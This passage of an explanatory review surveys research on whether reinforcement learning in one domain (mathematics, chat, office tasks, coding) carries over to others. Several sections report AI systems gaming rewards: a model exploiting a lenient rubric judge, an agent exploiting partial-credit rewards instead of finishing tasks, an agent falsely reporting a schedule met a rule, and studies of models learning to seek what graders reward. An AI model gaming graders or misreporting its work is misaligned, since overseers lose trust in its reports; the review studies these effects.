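| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the coding score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming, and sharply raised both conversation scores. Training on chat with a reward model improved conversation much more and improved mathematics almost as much, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The transfer from chat to code is less clear, because 24% of the chat prompts were about technology and computing.

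Training on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of the improvement that chat training produced on AlpacaEval, but 71% on Arena-Hard.

More training of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. Between the fifth and fifteenth passes through the prompts, the mathematics-trained model's AlpacaEval score rose only from 27.2 to 29.9, while the chat-trained model's rose from 42.4 to 61.2. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had earlier trained with a verifier on 230,000 web questions, scored 30.3. The score from training on 5,000 web questions was still rising slowly when the run ended, so the evidence for a ceiling is stronger for mathematics than for checkable questions in general.

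Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4 points on AlpacaEval for mathematics prompts and 13 for web prompts. The gain was larger for web prompts because their answers vary more in ways the reward model can judge. Two explanations of an economic idea can differ a great deal in ways that matter to a reader, while two correct solutions to a competition problem may differ little. Chat prompts could not be used with a verifier because they have no known answers to compare the replies with.

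Developers can combine training with a verifier and training with a reward model. Yin and colleagues trained a model first on mathematics with a verifier, then on chat with a reward model. It scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than with either kind of training alone, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval.

### Learning the format of an answer

A model trained only to continue text may contain the information needed to answer a question and still fail to present the answer properly. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the original model's replies reached the 4,096-token limit. After training on mathematics with the verifier, 3.2% did. Some of the gains might therefore come from learning to present answers properly and stop.

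Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting the errors on MATH500. Answers with correct reasoning but the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.6% after training on mathematics, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Format therefore explains little of the gain in mathematics.

The researchers did not sort the errors in coding or conversation, where some of their other results suggest that format matters much more. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, the HumanEval score fell from its original 58.5 to 7.3, but after five passes it was 81.1. The model is very unlikely to have forgotten how to program and then relearned it from mathematics problems, and the researchers attribute the early scores mainly to how quickly each run learned the response format. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 9.8 on MBPP, another coding test, and 43.1 after they corrected the way it wrote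 line breaks.

They also repeated four of the runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already had training as an assistant:

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None further | 43.6 | 54.9 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 46.8 | 56.7 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 47.8 | 56.1 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
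| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 56.7 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

Here, training on mathematics with a verifier hardly improved coding or conversation, while training on chat with a reward model still improved conversation substantially. Much of the Qwen model's improvement in conversation from mathematics training may therefore have come from a base model learning to behave like an assistant, which a model already trained as an assistant doesn't need to learn. But the Llama model is also smaller and from a different family, so the comparison can't prove this.

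Format also had a large effect in SWE-RL, in which Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model to fix bugs and then tested it on other subjects. Its score on MATH, a large set of competition problems, rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. But when they also accepted answers in a different format, the original model scored 70.9%, which reduced the gain from about 10 points to about 3. The trained model was also much better at predicting the output of short programs (75.5%, up from 61.9%), but a version trained by imitation scored 75.1%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score hardly changed. None of these tests involved open-ended conversation.

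### Ability that was already there

The choice of Qwen raises another problem, because models from this family can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are meaningless. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the change on MATH500, where it had started at 49.4%:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
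| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| One particular wrong answer to each problem | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random, half of the time) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must have learned the useful behaviour earlier. One such behaviour was reasoning by writing Python code without running it. The model's answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were spurious.

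In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace this effect to the rule that keeps a single update from changing the model too much. The limit is proportional to how often the model already makes a choice. If the limit is 20%, a choice the model makes 2% of the time can rise only to 2.4% before the algorithm stops encouraging it, while a choice it makes 90% of the time can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random rewards can therefore strengthen behaviours that are already common. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* offers a different explanation, that training activates shortcuts to memorised answers.

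Both explanations depend on what a model learned before this training. Spurious rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Even Qwen models did clearly better with correct rewards than with the others on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed their scores on that test by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

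Yin and colleagues didn't test random rewards, which would have shown directly how much of their gain depended on the scoring. Their Llama experiment partly addresses this concern, because the type of reward still mattered for conversation outside the Qwen family. However, the gains in mathematics and coding were much smaller with Llama.

They also gave the Qwen models 32 attempts per problem to see whether training had extended what they could solve. Over three years of AIME problems, the original model solved 33.3% at least once and the mathematics-trained model 38.9%. On the 2026 exam alone, which took place after Qwen3 came out, the original model solved 11 of 30 problems, the mathematics-trained model 9 and the chat-trained model 8. These numbers are too small to show that training did harm, but they are little evidence of new mathematical ability.

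### A language model as the judge

The conversation scores have their own weakness, since they came from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a relative of the models it was judging. Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the trained models again. The chat-trained model still came first, but all the scores were much lower:

| | AlpacaEval, Qwen judge | AlpacaEval, Gemini judge | Arena-Hard, Qwen judge | Arena-Hard, Gemini judge |
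|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Web, verifier | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps. With Gemini as the second judge, chat training's lead over mathematics training fell from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. The researchers didn't have Gemini judge the original model, so it is unclear how much mathematics training would have improved on it by Gemini's scores.

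Language models that judge replies often give higher scores to long, heavily formatted ones, and the chat-trained model wrote longer replies, with a median of 729 tokens on AlpacaEval compared with about 440 for the models trained with a verifier. But when Yin and colleagues adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still led the mathematics-trained one by 77.0 to 62.8. No people rated the replies, however, and a reward model and a judge may both give high scores to qualities that human readers don't value.

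### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

How a model learns mathematics also affects its other abilities. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Two others imitated correct solutions from a larger model, one with the larger model's long reasoning and one without it.

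| Test | Original | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Tasks with little reasoning, average of four tests | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

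Imitating long solutions improved mathematics almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but it greatly reduced performance on other tasks. Reinforcement learning avoided this damage, but the score for following instructions rose by less than a point, and more than half of the gain in the last row came from a single test, CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. All four tests in that row also have answers that software can check, so they provide little evidence about open-ended conversation.

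The difference is probably because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, while imitation trains it to write like another model. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities far less than imitation did. They also compared more than 20 existing models trained for reasoning and found the same general pattern, although those models differed in many other ways.

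Imitation also worked poorly in the Riverside experiments. The model's AlpacaEval score fell from 4.3 to 2.6 after it was trained to imitate 5,000 chat conversations. Its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 43.4 to 10.1 after it was trained to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, show how narrow imitation can go wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate counterexamples to false mathematical statements. When they then gave it true theorems in the same style of prompt, the share it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero, and it invented counterexamples instead. Reinforcement learning with a verifier that checked each counterexample then raised the share to 65%, although every statement in training was still false. The share reached only 34% when the model also got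 partial credit for counterexamples that met some of the conditions. Partial credit can help a model learn from hard tasks, as in the Kimi experiment, but here it also rewarded counterexamples that didn't disprove anything.

### Small models and short answers

The Riverside results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that gave a single reply without extended thinking, and replies during training were limited to 3,072 tokens. Qwen3-8B-Base showed the same pattern as the smaller model. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score from 14.2 to 35.6, and training on chat with a reward model raised it to 63.6. But an 8-billion-parameter model is still far smaller than the trillion-parameter Kimi model, and the researchers repeated only one training run to see how much the results vary by chance.

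Extended thinking might have changed the result, since many models learned to reason at length through mathematics training. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found that models trained to reason about mathematics did poorly at chat and creative writing. They then trained models to think before answering ordinary requests and used a reward model to score the final reply. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat tests after this training, compared with 35.8 in matched runs without the thinking.

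Long reasoning can therefore help in conversation, but the model seems to need training and rewards on conversation to use it well. But one run that started from the base version of Llama scored lower in creative writing with thinking than without it (80.9 against 84.2). The models were also small, and language models judged their chat replies.

### Rewards for subjects without a verifier

Some questions have a known answer, but replies to them are difficult to check automatically because a correct reply can use different words. For these questions, *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculates the reward from the model's own probabilities. The model first reasons about the question. Software then replaces the model's answer with the known one and measures the probability the model assigns to each token of the known answer. The reward is the average of these probabilities minus the average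 without any reasoning. For instance, if reasoning raises the average from 0.30 to 0.75, the reward is 0.45.

Yu and colleagues trained three models on questions from many subjects other than mathematics and compared the method with a rule-based verifier:

| Model | Original | Rule-based verifier | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9 | 54.7 | 56.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
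| Gemma2-2B-it | 24.3 | 32.4 | 33.8 |

The scores are averages over four tests of general reasoning. The method also outperformed the verifier on models other than Qwen, though its advantage was small for two of the models. This advantage depended on averaging the probabilities. When the researchers multiplied them instead, one improbable word could make the reward for a good answer very low, and the Qwen model's score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5. RLPR extends training on checkable answers to more subjects, but it still needs a known answer for every training question, so it does not extend to requests that have no right answer. The tests also consisted of questions with known answers.

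Rubrics can reach further. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular request, and a language model decides which of them a reply meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science, using reference answers as a guide. One way to calculate the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

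One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential items, the correct formula and a safe dose, each with a weight of 1. Three important items weigh 0.7 each, an optional one weighs 0.3, and a warning against correcting the acidity too quickly weighs 0.9, for a total of 5.3. With partial credit, a reply can score high despite a dangerous mistake. If it meets every criterion except the safe dose, it earns 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81.

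In their main comparison, the judge instead read the rubric and gave the whole reply a single rating. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the reply with a reference answer | 31.7% |
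| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer also gave most of the improvement over a plain rating. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, so it may favour a model trained on them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, reports that rubrics can also supplement verifiers, and cites a study in which combining the two worked better than using either alone.

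*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a more recent paper from Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues did their work, shows how a model can exploit the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the same judge as in the earlier study, and had three much stronger models check its decisions. Early in the medical training, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. The judge often gave credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

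A better judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even after training with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's replies, while models that graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its replies were less accurate, concise and relevant than before. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that even within a rubric, some aspects of quality got worse as the total score rose. They reduced this problem by having replies compete on each aspect separately, so that a model could no longer offset a decline in one aspect with gains in another.

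## From one kind of agent work to another

Most of the models trained on mathematics or chat gave single replies. An agent also has to choose tools, keep track of what it has found and notice when an action has failed. These demands are much the same whether it is repairing a program or reconciling two spreadsheets, so training on one kind of agent work might improve another. In experiments published in 2026, Xiaomi and Surge AI found improvements on other kinds of work, but researchers at Meta found that training an agent in one setting usually made it worse in others.

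### From code to other work

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes the largest of these experiments. MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters and uses about 15 billion for each token. Xiaomi first trained it to imitate millions of examples of conversation, reasoning, coding and agent work. The company then used reinforcement learning to train a coding specialist in about 120,000 environments. Many of the tasks came from GitHub issues, and the reward came from software tests. The agent could run shell commands, replace text and declare the work finished, but had no instructions on how to proceed.

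The model solved 67.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified before Xiaomi added the skills of its specialist models, the best of which solved 74.2%. Xiaomi reports that training on code also improved other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. It concludes that agent training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities".

Xiaomi discusses this result only briefly and describes no control, such as a run with the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else. The model had also practised all these kinds of work during the imitation stage, though not during the coding stage, so reinforcement learning on code may have strengthened skills it had recently learned.

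Other parts of the same report suggest that the benefits were uneven. Xiaomi says that improving one skill often makes others worse, which it calls the "see-saw" effect, and it developed a way to combine several specialist models to avoid this. For each benchmark, it lists the best available teacher for the combined model. On the science test GPQA-Diamond and a harder version of MMLU, the best teacher was the starting model. If the coding specialist was among the candidates, it can't have beaten the starting model on either test, but Xiaomi may have considered only specialists trained for each test's subject.

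### From office work to code

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, the company behind the Kimi experiment, tested the opposite direction in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion for each token, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web research and other office work. None of the tasks was software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens.

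The original Qwen model rarely completed a task, so the researchers first trained it to imitate another model, using 3,000 of Kimi K2.6's attempts at the same tasks that had scored above 0.9 out of 1. They then used reinforcement learning, with eight rollouts per task and a program that checked each result against several criteria.

A companion study, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, reports further tests of the same trained model:

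| Benchmark | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | Office work like that in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service in areas such as retail and banking | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to software repositories | 20.5% | 26.3% |
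| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult command-line tasks | 44.9% | 47.7% |

Every score rose, but there was only one training run, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. The gain of 5.8 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 of 731 tasks, while the gain of 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2 is only two or three tasks if this version has 89, as version 2.1 does.

Some of these benchmarks were also closer to the training than others. Mehta and colleagues modelled their office tasks on Toolathlon, reused some of its tools, and had considered Toolathlon scores when choosing the original model and its teacher. They kept the benchmark tasks out of training and did not use outside scores to set the reward or decide when to stop. The office tasks also involved terminals and the bash shell, which agents use when fixing repositories, so part of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro may come from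 practice with the command line.

### What the office training changed

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the transfer to what they call goal-directed execution, an agent's ability to stay on track in a long task. In their account, an agent repeatedly sets a goal, acts, updates its understanding of the situation and checks whether it has reached the goal. It breaks large goals into smaller ones, which go through the same cycle. When the researchers mapped one successful office task in this way, they found 53 goals nested up to ten levels deep.

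They compared attempts in which the original model failed and the trained one succeeded, and sorted the differences into four abilities.

Forming the right goal means turning a general request into a suitable next step. One task asked how often clicks on a homepage led to store visits. The original model divided clicks by visits and got rates above 100%. Its output described them as strange, but it continued with the same calculation. The trained model divided visits by clicks. In a repository for the forum software NodeBB, both models found existing functions that already did most of what the task required. The original model wrote its own version and changed how the program handled missing data, while the trained model reused the functions.

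Tracking the state of the work means collecting the relevant facts and keeping them available. When the original model read a spreadsheet with formulas in its cells, it discarded the formulas because they weren't numbers. The trained model reopened the file so that it showed the calculated values.

An agent also has to keep to a requirement when a smaller problem comes up. In a scheduling task, every course had to be at second-year level. The original model noted the rule and recognised that STAT1010 broke it. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it chose that course and said the schedule followed the rule. Similarly, in a coding task, the original model wrote a correct solution and then undid it to satisfy an outdated test.

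The last ability is verification. In a task about a library catalogue, the original model extracted 44 books, looked over its own file and treated the list as complete. The trained model compared two views of the source and found the same 347 authors in both before continuing.

Like those from the Kimi experiment, these examples are selected successes, so measurements over all 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro are more representative:

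| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Runs in which a passing test was followed by another edit | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Information read that the agent had already seen in the same run | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average lines added | 415.5 | 111.7 |

The large increase in testing fits the better testing habits that the same company reported in the Kimi experiment. But shorter patches aren't always better, and none of these figures measures whether an agent keeps to its original requirements.

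The researchers say they analysed all 12 held-out office tasks that only the trained model solved, but its score of 27.5% corresponds to 11 solved tasks, so the cases and the final scores probably come from different evaluation runs. This matters for SWE-Bench Pro, where they list 77 newly solved tasks but the net gain was about 42. If both counts came from the same run, the trained model would have failed about 35 tasks that the original had solved.

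### Other explanations for the gain

The imitation stage could account for much of the change. A model that copies 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6 may pick up Kimi's habits, including frequent checking. Mehta and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning.

The reward may also have encouraged persistence directly. Ritchie and colleagues describe it as the share of criteria that an attempt met, but the companion study adds a minimum for attempts that met fewer than half:

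```
minimum = 0.05 for each tool call, up to 0.30
        + 0.05 for finishing normally
        + 0.05 for using several different tools
reward  = the minimum or the share of criteria met, whichever is larger
```

An attempt that makes eight calls with four different tools, finishes normally and meets 2 of 10 criteria therefore earns 0.40 instead of 0.20, so the reward favors activity as well as results. In an earlier evaluation, the trained model's score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from 0% to 16.5%, perhaps partly because it had learned to attempt and finish such tasks. The reward did not specifically cover testing code or keeping to requirements, so it explains those changes less well.

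Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is a hypothesis. They chose tasks with many nested goals, scattered evidence, conflicting requirements and long chains of dependent steps, but they didn't remove any of these features to see whether the transfer disappeared. They also didn't train a second copy on an equal amount of software engineering, so it is unclear whether office tasks are an efficient way to improve a coding agent.

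### When training made other skills worse

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta and several universities trained an agent in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in the others. All four environments were text-only:

- WebShop: find a product that matches a customer's request.
- Sokoban: push a box to a target on a grid without getting it stuck.
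- ALFWorld: do household tasks, such as slicing an apple.
- SciWorld: carry out experiments in a laboratory.

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which almost never succeeded at WebShop or SciWorld. A model that starts near zero can't get noticeably worse, so the researchers prepared two improved starting versions. They trained one briefly with reinforcement learning on WebShop. They trained the other to imitate expert attempts at SciWorld and a mixture of the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each version in one environment for 150 steps and repeated every experiment three times.

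For the version prepared by imitation, the results were:

| Trained on | Change there | Average change on the other three | Average length of an observation | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 points | −2.2 points | 2,851 characters | 43.5 steps |
| Sokoban | +35.7 points | −3.7 points | 3,114 characters | 44.0 steps |
| WebShop | +28.7 points | −4.7 points | 3,063 characters | 33.9 steps |
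| ALFWorld | +60.6 points | −6.7 points | 1,572 characters | 42.0 steps |

All twelve scores on the other environments fell. With the other starting version, four of six fell and two rose by 1.5 points or less. Some declines were severe; for example, training that version on Sokoban cut its WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.0%.

Training on SciWorld and Sokoban did the least damage, and both environments had long observations and long attempts. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent keeps more of its general ability if it has to pick out relevant facts from a lot of information and plan many steps ahead. The environment's realism mattered less. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving objects around rooms, but training on ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle lowered it only to 13.0%.

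The evidence for these two predictors is thin. The researchers tested only four environments and looked for explanations after seeing the results. Their measure of planning also counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so it mixes the length of a task with its difficulty. It barely separates ALFWorld, at 42.0 steps, from SciWorld, at 43.5.

Training on ALFWorld also produced by far the largest gain, so it might have caused the largest loss elsewhere simply because it changed the model most. To test this, the researchers trained on Sokoban for twice as long. The gain on Sokoban rose to 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's, but the average loss elsewhere was only 4.7 points. The type of environment therefore seems to matter, although longer training also increased the loss, from 3.7 to 4.7 points for Sokoban and from 2.2 to 4.0 for SciWorld.

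### Adding irrelevant text

The researchers also changed one of the two properties deliberately, by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw in half of the training attempts. For example, the description of an ALFWorld room might mention a monitor showing a random shopping page, or say that a wall was blue. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

On average, the extra text helped in all six combinations of starting version and training environment tested. For example, after training on WebShop, the imitation version scored 25.8% on ALFWorld with the extra text and 17.0% without it. But the extra text mostly just made the drops in score smaller. Of the 15 scores on other environments, only the 25.8% was above its starting point, which was 21.9%.

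This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of four environments because only the text changed. Liu and colleagues treat it as proof that rich observations protect general ability. But an agent can ignore a blue wall, and it needs most of the information in a Sokoban grid. The experiment shows that learning to ignore distractions helps, which is not quite the same as learning to use a lot of relevant information.

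### Preparation and thinking

Imitation training before reinforcement learning protected the skills it covered but left others more vulnerable. When the researchers trained on WebShop, the ALFWorld score fell from 25.8% to 10.8% in the version without imitation, but only from 21.9% to 17.0% in the version that had imitated ALFWorld examples. On Sokoban, which was not in the imitation data, the score stayed at about 12.5% in the version without imitation but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the version with it. The ALFWorld and WebShop examples were the model's own attempts, both successful and failed, so exposure to an environment alone may be enough to protect performance there.

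Step-by-step thinking before each action also made a large difference in some cases. After training on ALFWorld, the imitation version solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks with thinking and 1.0% without it. Training on Sokoban raised the Sokoban score by 60.7 points without thinking and 35.7 points with it, but the ALFWorld score was then 9.2% without thinking and 20.0% with it. One explanation is that a model that acts without thinking first learns shortcuts suited to one environment. Models without thinking sometimes did better, particularly in tests on Sokoban.

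The researchers switched thinking off in both training and testing, and compared all the results with the same starting scores. A model may do worse at WebShop with thinking off, whatever its training, so the size of the gap from the starting scores doesn't show how much damage the training did.

### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments differ in almost every way that could matter:

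| | Xiaomi | Surge AI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 309 billion | 122 billion | 8 billion |
| Reinforcement learning | About 120,000 coding environments | 363 tasks in 27 categories | One simulated environment at a time |
| Earlier imitation | Many kinds of work | The same office tasks | None, or three of the four environments |
| Results on other work | Reported gains | Gains on all five outside benchmarks | Declines in 16 of 18 tests |

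The range of training tasks is probably an important part of the explanation. Xiaomi's environments all involved code but covered many projects and several programming languages. Surge AI's tasks required many different tools. In each of Meta's runs, every task had the same kind of world, the same commands and the same format, so a habit that worked only there could keep earning rewards.

Meta's training was also much more repetitive. With 16 tasks per step and eight attempts at each, 150 steps amount to 19,200 attempts in a single environment. Surge AI went through its 363 tasks once during reinforcement learning, which is about 2,900 attempts. When Mehta and colleagues went through the tasks a second and third time, performance stopped improving and then fell. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, partly because earlier research found that this makes a model forget less.

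Model size may matter just as much. A large model that already knows how to use a spreadsheet and a test program may mainly need to learn to use them more consistently, a habit that is useful in many environments. An 8-billion-parameter model that almost never completes a task has to learn how the specific environment works, which is less likely to help elsewhere. But this is a guess, because none of the three groups repeated its experiment with a model of a different size.

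Task length probably matters less than it first appears. Surge AI's successful attempts took 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls, and Meta's environments allowed up to 15 or 50 steps per attempt during training. The amount of text differed more, since one office task could fill 80,000 tokens or more, while Meta limited each prompt to a few thousand. Thinking can't explain the disagreement either, because Meta's main experiments used it and the scores still fell.

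The disagreement could also come partly from which results companies publish. Xiaomi was presenting a new model and Surge AI sells training tasks, so both benefit from evidence that training carries over widely. Meta's researchers had no comparable product to promote, and they repeated each run three times. The positive results could still be right, but a company is less likely to publish an experiment in which its product made an agent worse.

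A clearer test would train the same large model twice with equal computation, once in a single environment and once in many. If only the single-environment training hurt other skills, lack of variety would be the main cause. If neither did, Meta's result would probably apply mainly to small models.

### How one kind of training can help or harm

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has, which improves performance on some tasks but suppresses strategies that other tasks need. The evidence comes from comparing how Qwen models solve problems before and after training, but the same idea can apply to agents.

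In an invented example, an agent has two ways of working. It either inspects everything before it acts or acts at once. At first it inspects in 40% of attempts, and training on repository work raises this to 90%:

| Work | Success when it inspects first | Success when it acts at once | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories (trained) | 80% | 20% | 44% | 74% |
| Spreadsheets | 70% | 30% | 46% | 66% |
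| Tasks with a tight step limit | 10% | 50% | 34% | 14% |

The agent has learned nothing new about spreadsheets or about working quickly. Someone testing it would report that training on code transfers well if they used only spreadsheets, and poorly if they used only the tasks with a step limit.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. A trait here is any measurable feature of a model's output. In the equation's simplest form,

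change in the average trait = covariance of weight and trait / average weight

The weight is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of an output. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to have higher weights. Suppose a model has four equally likely ways of completing a task and runs tests in two of them. If training multiplies the probability of those two by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8, the share of attempts with tests rises from 50% to 60%. The equation gives the same increase of 10 percentage points, since the covariance is 0.1 and the average weight is 1.

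A trait can spread this way without earning any reward itself. If the two attempts with tests also happen to contain long comments, the share with long comments rises to 60% too. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They checked the equation on language models during reinforcement learning, and its estimates closely followed the measured changes. They warn that training can silently spread undesirable traits.

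The covariance between a habit and success depends only on the training tasks. A habit spreads because it goes along with success on those tasks, and it may be useful, irrelevant or harmful on others.

### What varied training may also teach

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, presents a similar framework called trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. They warn that, for a fixed amount of computation, the framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

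A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. If all of them are in one environment, a trick that works only there can be rewarded on every attempt, and so can a general strategy. If the developer divides them evenly among 100 environments, each such trick can be rewarded on only 100 attempts, while a general strategy can still be rewarded on all 10,000.

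This fits the contrast between Meta's results and Surge AI's. Reading the request carefully and checking the result work almost everywhere, so varied training should strengthen these strategies more than tricks suited to a single environment. Seeking reward, by working out what the grader will score and doing that, also works almost everywhere, so the framework predicts that varied training can favour this undesirable strategy too.

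Formal testing doubled in Surge AI's experiment, which could reflect more careful work or closer attention to the grader. The benchmarks were not designed to distinguish the two. The model did exploit an early reward scheme that gave credit for partial attempts. It learned to do well on the rewarded parts instead of finishing the task, so the researchers abandoned the scheme.

*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar prediction with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. Each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety of training by roughly the same factor makes up for it. Because this is a toy model, it can't show how varied training has to be before the effect appears in a real one.

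Evidence from real models is mixed. In the experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the behavior of later versions of o3 depended more on what they believed the grader would reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this effect with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The study was one person's course project, and variety was not the only difference between Olmo's training and o3's. The result still suggests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't always make a model seek reward.

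## Coding agents in business software and professional work

People already use coding agents for tax returns, note-keeping and other work unrelated to programming. Most office work takes place in software, and an agent that can write and run scripts can in principle operate any program that accepts commands. But scores on tests of how well agents do this work have ranged from under 2% to about 85%.

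### A simulated company and a command line

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) built a fictional company in Odoo, a system that keeps a business's sales, stock, purchasing, manufacturing and staff records in one database. The coding agent's only tool was the bash shell. It received login details, a folder for temporary files and basic examples of five types of record, but no full documentation, so it had to learn how the system worked by running code.

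Each task combined an instruction with rules. In one task, one customer needed 40 chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another customer needed 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The company had to keep a gross margin of at least 25%, minimise its purchasing costs and leave the list price unchanged. Both budgets allow up to $300 per chair, so each chair can cost the company at most $225. The requirements also affect one another. If the company had 50 chairs in stock, filling the urgent order first would leave 10 for the second customer. The company would then have to build 20 more, and the cheapest parts supplier might deliver too late. The agent had to find a plan and then enter the matching sales, purchasing and manufacturing orders.

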